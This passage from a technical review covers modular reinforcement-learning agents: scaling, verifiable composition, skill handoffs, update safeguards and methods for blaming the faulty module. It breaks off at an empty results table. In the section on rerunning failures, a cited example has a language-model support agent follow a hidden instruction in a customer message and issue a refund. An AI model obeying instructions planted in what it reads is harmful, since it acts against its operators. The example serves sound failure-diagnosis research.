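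Reinforcement-learning networks often get worse when researchers enlarge them. Rainbow's score fell by about 40% when the researchers made its second-to-last layer eight times wider, but rose by about 20% when they replaced that layer with a mixture of experts and increased the number of experts from one to eight. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the widened layer had about as many weights as the eight-expert mixture. The mixture also kept its advantage when the researchers divided each expert's size by the number of experts.

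The best version was the "soft" one, in which every expert receives weighted averages of the whole input. A version that sent each piece of the input to a single expert did not improve as the number of experts grew. Obando-Ceron and colleagues attributed the benefit to sparsity, meaning that the layer's structure leaves out many possible connections. But Rainbow also improved with only one expert, when work cannot be divided among experts.

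*Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) followed up on this clue by testing the parts of the layer one at a time. An Atari agent first turns the screen into a grid of features, for example 10 × 10 positions with 32 numbers each. A standard agent "flattens" this grid into a single list of 3,200 numbers. A mixture layer instead keeps a separate list of 32 numbers, called a token, for each of the 100 positions, and applies the same expert to many tokens.

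This change of input accounted for most of the benefit. A single expert enlarged to the total size of several performed as well as they did. Keeping the grid as tokens also produced significant gains in an agent with no experts. Scrambling the grid before cutting it into tokens reduced performance, so the layout of the screen matters. The experts in the full mixture were largely redundant and had not specialised in different tokens. The results held across all 60 Atari games and with a different image-processing network.

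*Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that training the Q-network with a classification loss instead of squared error improved mixture agents by about the same factor whether they had one expert or eight.

The best argument for mixtures of experts is that they let a network grow without performing worse, which was useful even before anyone knew why it happened. They are weak evidence for modular agents in general, however, because all the experts learn from the same reward and the same error, and none is assigned its own subtask. The benefit also didn't appear in actor-critic methods such as PPO, which many of the modular agents in this report use.

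### Enlarging the plain network

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, asked the same question about learning many tasks at once. They used Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks on which CompoNet had shown almost no transfer, in sets of 10 and 50 tasks. Three specialised designs had reported good results on them:

- Soft Modularization learns how strongly to use each part of the network for each task.
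- PaCo stores a common set of weights and mixes them differently for each task.
- MOORE gives several experts distinct representations to learn and combines them for each task.

All three specialised designs had more weights than the simple networks they were usually compared with. McLean and colleagues took a plain network with three hidden layers and one output layer per task and widened it to match the number of weights in each specialised design. With ten seeds and two million training steps per task, the plain network matched or beat all three. Further widening helped, with diminishing returns.

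The comparison is careful but has some weak points. To test the architectures alone, the researchers reimplemented the specialised designs without the extra training techniques that two of them had used. Their version of MOORE succeeded on 83.2% of the ten tasks, while its designers had reported 88.7%, so that comparison slightly favoured the plain network. On 50 tasks, the two figures were nearly equal, at 72.0% and 72.9%. The plain network also has a separate output layer for each task, so it is already slightly modular. A fair conclusion is that these three designs had not shown an advantage beyond their size on Meta-World. McLean and colleagues note that the benchmark's tasks are short and similar to one another and give frequent rewards, which probably favours sharing between tasks.

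They also found that reducing the actor's layers from 1,024 units to 400 or 200 hardly affected performance, but reducing the layers of the critic, the network that estimates Q-values, had a large effect. The critic probably needs more capacity because it has to represent a different value function for every task. An engineer who wants separate modules could therefore train small separate actors with one large shared critic.

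These results seem to contradict the platform experiment, where a wider shared network did worse and adding phases made it worse still. McLean and colleagues found the opposite trend in one respect. Many units in their largest networks had stopped responding with 10 tasks, but almost none had with 50. Unresponsive units are a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn.

A difference in training methods could explain this. McLean's agent learned off-policy from stored experience, and each update used an equal number of samples from every task, so it kept training on all of them. The platforms' shared policy learned on-policy, only from the phases it had just passed through. Meta-World tasks are also separate episodes, with no handoffs between them. To measure how much of the specialists' lead depends on having separate modules, one could train the platforms' shared policy on balanced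 samples from all 20 phases and give it as many weights as the 20 specialists combined.

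## Experiments in replacing or retraining one module

Matched comparisons measure how well agents learn a task, whereas repair starts with an agent that mostly works but has a failure to fix. An engineer has to specify what each module must achieve, find the one that falls short, retrain or replace it, and retest the whole agent. The last step matters most, because a module can improve on its own test and still make the agent worse.

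### Dividing a success requirement among modules

Suppose the home robot fetches a cup, carries it to the living room and docks, with one module for each stage. The modules succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.95, so the whole trip succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.72. The owner wants 0.85. If the other two modules stay as they are, the carrying module has to reach

$$\frac{0.85}{0.95 \times 0.95} \approx 0.94$$

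Retraining the other two modules would not be enough, because the trip would succeed only 80% of the time even if both were perfect. A perfect carrying module would raise the trip's success rate to 90%, so a target above 90% would also require improving a second module.

Multiplying the modules' success rates is valid only if each rate holds for the states in which its module actually starts, so each module's requirement $p_c$ has to hold from every entry state. Neary, Verginis and colleagues built a framework around this condition in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) and extended it in 2023.

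The framework plans with a high-level Markov decision process that leaves out what happens inside each module. Each state is a group of environment states from which the same modules can start, and each action is a module. Running module $c$ leads to the next group with probability $p_c$ and to a failure state with probability $1 - p_c$. The model is small enough for standard planning methods to find the best order of modules.

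Neary and colleagues prove that if every module meets its requirement, the real agent succeeds at least as often as the model predicts. The proof adds one module at a time. If the agent reaches a group of states at least as often as predicted, and the next module succeeds from each of those states with probability at least $p_c$, then that module's overall success probability is at least $p_c$ however often the agent starts in each state. The prediction therefore remains a lower bound after that module, and the same argument applies to each later module until the agent reaches the goal.

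To divide the overall requirement, the framework looks for the smallest module requirements that still make the task feasible. If the agent may fail with probability at most $\delta$, it solves

$$\min \sum_c p_c \quad \text{such that some plan reaches the goal with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

The solver chooses the plan and the requirements together. For each group of states $s$ and module $c$, it uses $x(s,c)$, the expected number of times the plan runs $c$ from $s$. On the robot's trip, the plan always runs the fetching module once. It runs the carrying module $p_{\text{fetch}}$ times on average and the docking module $p_{\text{fetch}}\,p_{\text{carry}}$ times, so the probability of reaching the goal is the product of the three modules' success probabilities. Modules outside the chosen plan get a requirement of zero and don't need training.

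The framework then uses the training results to revise the division. It minimizes the total shortfall, $\sum_c (p_c - \hat\sigma_c)$, where $\hat\sigma_c$ is module $c$'s measured success rate. Each requirement $p_c$ must be at least $\hat\sigma_c$, and must equal it once the module has used up its training allowance. The framework trains the module with the largest shortfall and solves the problem again.

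For the home robot, this gives the same answer as the worked example. Raising the lowest of several factors by a given amount increases their product most, so the solver raises the carrying module's requirement to 0.94 and leaves the others unchanged. If that module stalled at 0.84, no improvement to the other two could bring the trip to 0.85. The solver would then look for a plan without the carrying module, though there might not be one.

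### Crossing the labyrinth

Neary and colleagues tested this on a grid version of their labyrinth, which the agent has to cross with a probability of at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, which ends the attempt, and each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. Twelve modules each move the agent between particular points in the rooms. Each module trained with PPO in sessions of 50,000 steps, up to 500,000 in total, and the researchers measured its success rate over 300 attempts after each session.

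The first plan used four modules to take the shortest route, straight down through the lava rooms. Two of them needed success rates of about 0.97, and the others needed nearly 1. But the module for the upper lava room reached only 0.88 after its full 500,000 steps, so this route could not achieve 0.95 overall however good the other modules became. At 800,000 steps in total, the framework switched to a longer route around the lava, which used five other modules. Each needed a success rate of 0.99, giving $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$ overall, and all five reached it. The whole run took about 1.5 million steps. Throughout training, the agent's measured success rate stayed close to the model's prediction.

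The experiment shows well how to decide which module needs more training. It is a weaker test of repair, because no module developed a fault after the agent was working. When a module did not improve, the framework avoided it, which is possible only if there is another way to complete the task. A robot with one gripper, for example, has no alternative to its grasping module.

In practice, the guarantee is also weaker than the theorem's. The theorem needs a success rate that holds from the worst entry state, but the researchers measured an average over randomly chosen ones. A module that always succeeds from nine entry states and succeeds 90% of the time from a tenth has an average of 0.99, even if the previous module usually leaves the agent in the tenth. With 300 attempts, an estimate of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.006. For the product of five such estimates, it is about 0.013,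 while the plan exceeded its target by only 0.001. Neary and colleagues call the estimates rough, and an engineer who needed 0.95 would have to run more tests or set a higher target.

A monolithic agent needed roughly 30 million steps to meet the same requirement. In a version where the agent rolls a ball through the labyrinth, the monolithic agent still failed after more than 13 million steps, while the modular one needed 450,000. The researchers say this comparison is unfair because the modular agent was given the entry and exit conditions. Both agents also started from scratch, so the result gives little evidence about which is easier to fix.

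The 2023 extension also tests reuse. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained on them in order. Each module observed its position relative to its own entry point, so it could work wherever that room appeared. The first labyrinth took three modules and 150,000 steps. The second reused two of those modules and needed one new one. The fourth needed no training. Before the agent had taken a step there, the researchers used the model to establish that it would meet the 0.95 requirement.

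Most zero-shot experiments can only measure success after the fact, so a prediction made in advance is useful. It would also help with repair, because an engineer who improved a module could put its new success rate into the models of all the labyrinths that use it and recalculate the predictions. This works only if the new module still ends in states from which the next one can start.

### When the next module has never seen the state it inherits

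Suppose the engineer retrains the carrying module and it reaches the required success rate of 0.94. But its new route approaches the living room from the other side of the sofa, where the docking module never trained, and the docking module's success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The whole trip then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.54, down from 0.72 before the repair.

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, measured how large this effect can be. Their simulated household robot learned a library of skills from demonstrations instead of rewards. An AI agent calls the skills one after another, and a second model checks camera images to decide whether each has finished. The researchers first tested the skills from states saved at the start of successful demonstrations. The robot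 picked up an object in 28 of 29 attempts, moved to a place in 27 of 35, and opened a door in all seven.

They then ran ten household tasks three times each, with every skill starting where the last one had stopped. On average, the robot completed 19.5% of the steps in a task's plan. If errors simply multiplied from step to step, and each skill succeeded at its isolated rate, the robot would on average complete about 41% of a twelve-step plan that alternated moving and picking up before its first failure. On the three tasks with twelve-step plans, it completed 22%, 8% and 0%, even though the agent could retry. The size of the gap is uncertain because the samples are small, the two tests scored success differently, and one person scored the full tasks without crediting alternative plans. But it is large enough to suggest that the states left by earlier skills caused much of the failure.

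Many of these skills had met their own exit conditions. A robot can finish moving to a can when the can is in view but out of reach, and opening a door can move the next object out of sight. Rui and colleagues changed the check after each move to require the object to be within arm's reach. The new check detected 12 more failures of this kind and led to 25 more attempts to move closer. The most common problem was still that the robot could not get from its current state to a suitable one, so the modules also have to learn to recover when a stricter check stops a bad handoff.

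### Training modules for the handoff

One remedy is to train each module from the states in which the previous one really ends, a method that Alexander Clegg and others introduced in 2018 as policy sequencing. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, used it to teach a simulated robot arm to lift a cube. After training the reaching module, they ran it 500 times, saved the state at the end of each success, and started the grasping module's training from random samples of those states. They did the same between grasping and lifting. The table gives the results over 15 seeds and 450 attempts:

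| Module | Success rate alone | Success rate in the chain | Failures in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.978 | 0.956 | 20 |
| Grasp | 0.940 | 0.912 | 38 |
| Lift | 0.987 | 0.985 | 6 |

The modules did nearly as well in the chain as alone, so the handoffs reduced success only slightly. The whole chain succeeded with probability 0.858. To raise this to 0.90, an engineer would retrain the grasping module, which would need to reach about 0.956.

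A monolithic agent had a higher average score than the chain, at 0.914, but needed about 292,000 steps compared with the chain's 195,000. Its results varied more between seeds, and its worst seed scored 0, while the chain's worst scored 0.667. The two differed in their rewards, limits on movement and use of a scripted grip, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modules.

Nouri and colleagues then froze the three modules and trained a fourth to place the cube on top of another one. The frozen modules lifted the cube in 385 of 450 attempts, almost exactly as often as before, although they could now retry after running out of time. The new module succeeded in 322 of those 385, for an overall stacking rate of 0.716. This is good evidence that a chain of modules can be extended without retraining the existing ones. But adding a module at the end is the easy case, because no later module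 has to start from the states it produces. Replacing the reaching module would change where the grasping module starts.

Policy sequencing gets harder as chains grow. If the second module has to start from more states, it usually ends in more states too, and the third must then cover an even larger set. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, dealt with this by also rewarding each module for ending where the next one can start. They trained an extra network $D^{i+1}$ to output 1 for states from which module $i+1$ had started and succeeded, and 0 for states in which module $i$ had ended. The reward for module $i$ became

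$$R^i = \lambda_1 R^i_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 R^i_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda_3 D^{i+1}(s_{\text{end}})$$

The second term rewards behaviour that resembles recorded demonstrations, and the third rewards the agent only when it completes the subtask. The weights $\lambda$ determine how much each term contributes.

They tested the method in simulation on a table and a chair that a robot arm assembles in four steps. The table gives the average share of the four steps completed over five seeds, with the rate of complete assembly in brackets where they report it:

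| Method | Table | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for the whole task | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Four modules, policy sequencing | 0.63 (59%) | 0.77 (0%) |
| Four modules, with the reward for good end states | 0.90 (87%) | 0.89 (56%) |

Every method in the table trained for 200 million steps, so the modular agents had no more experience than the others. They did have four policy networks instead of one, and the simulator could start directly at any of the four steps. On the chair, the policy sequencing agent learned the first three steps but never the fourth, because the third module left the parts in too many different positions. The researchers plotted the third module's end states during training and found that their range grew under policy sequencing but shrank with the extra reward.

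The extra reward could also have helped the phase specialists that walked into a trap because their reward ended with their own phase. No later specialist could have succeeded from inside the trap, so the extra network would probably have given states there a low score.

The method has a drawback for targeted repair because Lee and colleagues continue to train all the modules together, so no module stays as it was. An engineer could adapt the method by freezing the docking module and using its network $D$ only to reward the carrying module during retraining, but Lee and colleagues did not test this version.

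Other methods leave more of the agent unchanged. One adds a short connecting policy between two modules, so both can stay frozen. According to *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a policy gets feedback only once the next module earns a reward, so a 2019 method added an estimate of how promising each state is as a starting point. Lee and colleagues note that a connecting policy can fail if the two modules are too far apart, or if something in the world has to change first, such as the position of a table leg. The method in *SkillWeave* (2026) extends the end of the earlier module instead of adding a connecting policy, and keeps steering until the state is close enough to those from which the next module learned to start. *BOSS* (2025), a benchmark for long robot tasks, adds another approach, contrastive learning, which has been used to learn rewards that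 bring a module's end states closer to the next module's start states.

These methods assume that each module finishes before the next one starts. If the dog runs across the hall and the robot has to abandon the cup halfway, the next module may start from almost any state. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as a gap in earlier work and notes that existing connecting policies determine when to hand over control, but never which of the next module's possible starting states would be best.

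### One policy against four on a clock

An agent can also fail because of how it switches between modules, even if the modules are good. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, studied a system that numbers the versions of its learned modules, tests each version before installing it and can return to an older one. In their main task, two simulated robot arms have 500 steps to fit a peg into a hole, and an episode succeeds only if the peg is in place at the last step.

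The system's documentation described a module for each of four stages: reach, grasp, lift and place. The researchers read the code and found that each module had trained alone on the whole task. A clock switched control between modules about every 62 steps, cycling through all four twice per episode, regardless of what the arms were doing.

At first, this agent seemed much better than a monolithic one. Its best success rate averaged 55.6% over three seeds, against 13.3%. But it had ten times as much training in each round, 200,000 steps against 20,000, and its three seeds ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. Qin and colleagues therefore gave a single whole-task policy 200,000 steps per round too. They compared the agents over eight rounds with four seeds each, and included a version in which a trained network selected the module:

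| Measure | One policy | Four policies on a clock | Four policies, learned switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best success rate | 95.0% | 3.3% | 14.2% |
| Episodes that reached the goal position | 69% | 28% | 24% |
| Share of those still holding it at the end | 0.734 | 0.023 | 0.119 |

The single policy outperformed both modular agents with about a quarter of the weights. On the last measure, its worst seed (0.519) beat the best seed of either modular agent (0.326). An exact test of each comparison gives $p = 0.029$, the lowest possible with four seeds per agent, or 0.057 after correcting for two comparisons. The learned switching did little better than the clock because the network had learned to imitate it. Only one of its four seeds did much better.

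The bottom row suggests the cause. The agent lacked the stopping rule that an option has, so a module that got the peg into the hole lost control at the next switch, and the next module had not learned to keep the peg there. To test this, Qin and colleagues kept the clock agent's trained modules and changed only the switching rule, so that whichever module was in control when the peg first reached the goal position kept control until the end of the episode. With 30 episodes per seed, the agent held the position in 32 of the 56 episodes that reached it, compared with 4 of 58 under the clock. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, and all four seeds improved.

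This repair worked without changing any module, because the fault was in the arbitrator, but it was only partial. The repaired agent still reached the goal position in fewer than half of its episodes, so better switching alone would not have made up for the training that each module lacked. Qin and colleagues limit their conclusion to this arrangement, on one task and with one learning algorithm. Since every module had trained on the whole task, the result is not evidence about modules that each learn a real stage of it.

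### Deciding whether to install an update

After retraining, an engineer has to decide whether to install the new version. On the peg task, Qin and colleagues compared two safeguards with a baseline of installing every version. They planted twelve faults, three in each of four runs, by replacing newly trained versions with copies they had damaged by adding random noise to the weights.

The first safeguard, a promotion gate, tested the new version and the current one on 30 fresh episodes each. It installed the new version only if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current version's. The second, rollback, installed every new version, then restored the previous one if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

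| Rule | Faults stopped or reversed | Average loss of reward when a fault arrived | Undamaged versions wrongly or needlessly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install everything | 0 of 12 | 14.5% | none |
| Promotion gate | 12 of 12 | none | 22.5% rejected |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | none |

The gate's perfect score was close to guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the noise so that damage would clearly exceed the 10% limit. The damaged versions lost between 16% and 36% of their reward. The rejection rate for undamaged versions is more informative. It was more than a fifth overall, and 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% in the four runs. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because ordinary training can also make a module worse and nobody checked which versions were good.

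Chance probably explains some of the rejections too. Suppose the current module and its replacement both succeed 90% of the time, and the gate compares them on 30 episodes each. The difference in measured success rates has a standard error of nearly 0.08, so the replacement would seem more than 10% worse about one time in eight. With 300 episodes each, this would almost never happen. Testing on a physical robot is slow, so an engineer has to choose between rejecting good repairs and running many more tests.

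Rollback raised no false alarms and missed three faults, all in the same run. In a follow-up test, the researchers added different amounts of noise to the final modules. The alarm never went off for small amounts, which lowered reward by less than the 15% limit. The amount used in the main experiment lowered reward by only about 18% in two of the four seeds, so ordinary variation could bring the loss below the limit, which explains the missed faults. Both safeguards also compare a version only with recent ones, so they can miss a slow decline. If three successive repairs each lowered reward by 9%, with enough time between them, both safeguards could let all three through, and reward would have fallen by about 25%.

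The experiment added noise to all four modules at once, so it doesn't show whether one module can be replaced without disturbing the others. It does support testing the whole agent before installing an update, because rollback happens only after the robot has performed badly.

A repair test also needs to measure whether the robot still completes its tasks. Qin and colleagues built a safety layer that checked every movement, and on five single-arm tasks it removed 98% to 100% of the safety violations they provoked. It did so mostly by cancelling the robot's movements. Because a forbidden zone lay in the middle of the work area, the layer cancelled 75% to 100% of all commands, and the robot completed none of the six tasks. Few of the modules in that test could complete a task anyway, but a repair test could mislead in the same way. If an engineer checks only that the home robot no longer drops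 cups, a robot that no longer picks them up will pass.

### The missing comparison with a monolithic agent

None of these experiments compares repairing one module with giving a monolithic agent the same amount of extra training on the same failure. Neary and colleagues trained their monolithic agent from scratch, Nouri and colleagues trained both kinds of agent but repaired neither, and Qin and colleagues planted faults only in the modular agent. The door-and-key experiments by Chang and colleagues come closest, since both kinds of agent relearned one changed decision. The modular agent recovered much faster, but the agents had at most three decisions to make, and each module was a single action.

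The cube-lifting agents would be a good starting point for a proper test, since grasping caused 38 of the chain's 64 failures. An experimenter could train the grasping module for another 50,000 steps, starting from the reaching module's end states, and train the monolithic agent for another 50,000 steps on the whole task. Both agents would then attempt the same cube positions as before, and the experimenter would count the failures fixed and the successes lost. The modular agent's budget would include the search for the faulty module, which the monolithic agent can skip. The monolithic agent can also adjust its reach and grasp together if the problem is in how they fit together.

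## Experiments in finding the module at fault

Before retraining a single module to repair an agent, an engineer has to know which module is at fault. For more than twenty years, researchers have developed methods that automatically divide blame between modules, at first to train the modules and more recently to debug teams of language-model agents. Many of their tests measure how well the agent performs afterwards, and only some check whether the method blamed the right part.

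### Crediting the module that predicted best

Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002), in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave each module a model that predicts how the state will change and a controller that learns from reward. After every step, the agent compares each module's prediction $\hat y_i$ with the change $y$ that it observed, and computes a responsibility signal:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{-\|y-\hat y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|y-\hat y_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

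The signals $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and $\sigma$ sets how sharply they favour the best predictor. Module $i$'s action counts in proportion to $\lambda_i$, and the module learns from $\lambda_i\delta$, where $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose a home robot has one mopping module that learned on tiles and another that learned on carpet. It drives for a second and covers 0.30 m. The tile module predicted 0.40 m and the carpet module 0.28 m. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the responsibilities are about 0.13 for the tile module and 0.87 for the carpet module. An error of −1 therefore changes the carpet module a good deal and the tile module only slightly.

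Doya and colleagues tested the method on a hunter that chases prey on a 7 × 7 grid. In each trial the prey moves in one of four diagonal directions, which the hunter cannot observe directly. Over ten runs, the hunter's average number of steps came close to the minimum, and each of its four modules specialised in one direction. A version of Singh's system, which assigned responsibility by how well each module predicted reward, did not do significantly better than ordinary Q-learning. When the prey is far away, its direction hardly affects the expected reward, but a single movement reveals it.

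In another test, the agent practiced swinging up a pendulum for 50 trials, then began alternating between that pendulum and one ten times as long. For about 30 trials the agent failed with the new pendulum and got worse with the old one too. The modules then divided the two pendulums between them, although in four of the ten runs this took up to 150 trials. Weighting the updates by responsibility limited the damage to the old skill but did not prevent it.

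A responsibility signal measures which module best predicts the present situation, not which module caused it. If the docking module correctly predicts that the wheels will scrape along the wall, it receives nearly all of the penalty, even though the carrying module put the robot there.

### When the reward comes after the handoff

Samejima, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *Inter-module credit assignment in modular reinforcement learning*, addressed this problem. Each controller judges an action partly by its own module's estimate $V_i$ of the future reward from the next state. At a handoff, the next state belongs to another module, whose estimate the controller ignores. They therefore added the missing value to the reward of the module that is losing control:

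$$r_i(t) = r(t) + \frac{\lambda_i^-(t)}{\sum_k \lambda_k^-(t)^2}\;\gamma\sum_j\big(\lambda_j(t+1)-\lambda_j(t)\big)V_j(x_{t+1})$$

Here $\lambda_i^-$ equals $\lambda_i$ if module $i$'s responsibility is falling and 0 otherwise. When the carrying module hands over completely to the docking module, the added term is $\gamma(V_{\text{dock}} - V_{\text{carry}})$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the carrying module's value for its final state is 1. If the robot faces the charger and the docking module's value for that state is 8, the carrying module earns a bonus of 6.3. If the robot faces the wall and the docking module's value is 2, the bonus is 0.9. The carrying module therefore gets a smaller bonus for a bad final state before the docking module has moved.

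In the test, a hunter had to catch four kinds of prey in a fixed order and received its reward only after the fourth. It reached a nearly optimal policy faster with the added term than with responsibility weighting alone. On a pendulum that earned reward only near the top, responsibility weighting rarely succeeded within 200 trials. The reward for the upright module did not reinforce the module that starts the swing, a problem the added term fixed.

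However, the bonus depends on the next module's estimates. If the docking module breaks, its value estimates for every arrival will fall, and the carrying module's bonus will shrink even though that module works as well as before. An engineer who took the smaller bonus to mean that the carrying module was at fault would retrain the wrong module. Neither of these studies introduced a fault to test which module the bonus would identify.

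Sending the outcome to every module is easier than identifying the module responsible for it. *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (Armstrong, 2026) studies a tree of selectors in which only the top one is told whether the task succeeded. Each selector below it on the active path infers the outcome from whether its parent has just become more or less likely to choose it. In simulation, all 4.15 million of these inferences were correct. But every selector on the path receives the same outcome, so the method cannot identify which one chose badly. Armstrong also excludes outcomes that several siblings produce together and leaves open the case of several faulty levels.

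### Replacing one module at a time

A more direct way to find a fault is to swap in a different module and see whether the agent does better. Suppose a robot has a planner that chooses routes and a controller that drives along them, and an engineer has a better version of each:

| Planner | Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.40 |
| New | Old | 0.50 |
| Old | New | 0.45 |
| New | New | 0.90 |

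The new planner alone adds 0.10 and the new controller alone adds 0.05. Together they add 0.50, which is 0.35 more than the sum of their separate gains. Perhaps the new planner chooses short routes through narrow gaps that only the new controller can manage. An engineer who tested one replacement at a time might reject both.

Starting with the improved robot and restoring one old part at a time distorts the result in the opposite direction. Putting the old planner back lowers performance by 0.45, and putting the old controller back lowers it by 0.40. Those losses add up to 0.85, well over the 0.50 that the two parts contribute together.

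Small effects take many attempts to detect because the results are noisy. To distinguish a success rate of 0.45 from one of 0.40 by two standard errors, the engineer needs about 780 attempts with each version. At five minutes per attempt on a physical robot, testing one module takes 130 hours.

The test also requires a better module, and replacing one module can improve performance even when the fault lies in another. A new docking module that can turn round in a tight space would raise the success rate even if the real problem was how the carrying module parked the robot.

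### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a module's contribution over every order in which the engineer could make the replacements. For $n$ modules, with $v(S)$ the success rate after replacing the set $S$,

$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \not\ni m} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{m\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the example, the planner adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.275. The controller adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its value is 0.225. The two values add up to the full gain of 0.50, as Shapley values always do.

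The Shapley values don't show how the modules depend on each other. A robot in which the new planner alone raised success to 0.675 and the new controller alone raised it to 0.625 would have the same Shapley values as the original robot. An engineer with time for one repair could get more than half of the gain in that robot by replacing the planner, but the same repair gains only 0.10 in the original robot. Before choosing a repair, the engineer should also look at the joint part of the gain, which is $0.50 - 0.10 - 0.05 = 0.35$ in the original robot.

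Exact Shapley values also require testing every combination of old and new modules. Three modules have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024. Sampling a few random orders for swapping in the new modules requires fewer tests but adds noise to already noisy estimates.

### Rerunning a failure from one step

An engineer who has no better module to swap in can still rerun the one that failed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this for language-model agents, whose decisions vary from run to run. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent finds the order, decides to grant the refund, pays it and sends a courteous reply. The payment does the damage, but it only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

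To test a step, the program keeps everything before it unchanged, has the same model make that decision again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It does this many times and measures how much less often the run fails. Redoing an early, harmless step also redoes every later one, including the one that caused the failure, so the harmless step seems to have an effect. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which deciding again still makes a reliable difference.

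The rule found the right step in an artificial three-step problem whose middle step determined the outcome. In a second artificial problem, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong. Repeating both steps would prevent the failure 91% of the time, which implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time. Repeating the first step also repeats the second and so prevents 91% of failures, while repeating only the second prevents 70%. These separate effects add up to far more than the 91% from repeating both. Shah's Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and almost zero for the irrelevant step, which is correct.

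The cause of failure was known in these tests, which is rare in tests of blame assignment, but Shah did not test the method on real failures with known causes. For a robot, the rule may also blame a module that acts after the one at fault. For example, if the carrying module leaves the robot in a bad position and the docking module can recover from it half of the time, deciding again during docking makes a reliable difference to the outcome, so the rule blames docking even though carrying caused the failure.

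Reruns need a simulator that can restore an exact earlier state. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and a physical robot cannot undo dropping a cup. Online language models also give slightly different outputs for the same input. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) avoids reruns by estimating causes and Shapley values from existing logs. However, logs contain only the decisions the agent made, so the effects of other decisions must be estimated with a model.

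### Reading the trace and asking a language model

An execution trace often contains evidence about individual modules that an overall score lacks. For example, it may show that a tool predicted a rise in a share price that then fell, or that a module stopped without meeting its exit condition. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AEL*, combined trace reading, replacement and Shapley values in one credit scheme and compared it with two alternatives. Their agent has a planner, twelve tools and a memory of past episodes, and uses a frozen language model to divide money between ten shares and cash.

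- **Equal credit** gives every module the same reward, based on the outcome.
- **The combined scheme** gives a weight of 0.2 to the trace, 0.3 to the effect of replacing a module with its default, and 0.5 to its Shapley value. In the trace, a tool's credit depends on how often its predictions were right, and memory's credit on how many of the retrieved entries were useful.
- **The language-model scheme** has a model read each module's output and the result, then give each module a score from −1 to 1.

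The language model's diagnoses can be sensible. After one loss of 0.31%, it gave the planner −0.6 for buying too many technology shares despite a risk warning, the tools +0.3 for producing that warning, and memory +0.4 for retrieving a relevant lesson from earlier episodes. A Shapley value would not distinguish a correct warning that the planner ignored from a wrong one.

Equal credit nevertheless did best, with a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 2.13 over five seeds, against 1.49 for the language-model scheme and 1.04 for the combined scheme. Xu and colleagues conclude that elaborate credit schemes add more noise than signal when outcomes are as random as hourly share prices.

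The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of dividing blame because only one part of the agent, the policy for retrieving memories, was learning. The elaborate schemes could therefore only change that policy's reward. The test period also covered just 28 hourly returns, which estimate the long-run yearly Sharpe ratio with a standard error of about 6. All the schemes traded in the same hours, which removes some of the noise from the comparison, but the ranking could change in another period.

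The paper's appendices give different figures for the two schemes that lost to equal credit. After the researchers fixed errors in the credit code, the combined scheme scored −0.07 and the language-model scheme −0.53. Before the fixes, a version that also learned which tools to use scored 1.96 with equal credit, 1.87 with the language model and 1.51 with the combined scheme. Equal credit is ahead in every set of figures, but the size of its lead is unclear.

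### How often does a language model blame the right agent?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested diagnosis directly in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents take turns on a task. Each failure is labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The agents are modules in the sense used here, and they hand off work mostly as text.

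A step counts as decisive if correcting it, and then continuing correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest gets the label. In the earlier example with a planner and a controller, the planner therefore gets all the blame, because continuing correctly after its mistake includes driving well. This is odd, since replacing the planner alone adds only 0.10. Shah's rule picks the latest step that matters, so the two methods could blame different modules for the same failure and each be correct by its own definition.

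Three experts spent a total of 84 hours assigning the labels from the logs. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they sometimes disagreed before discussing a case, so the labels are careful opinions more than established causes.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the same answers. It either read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model did not know the solution to the task:

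| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
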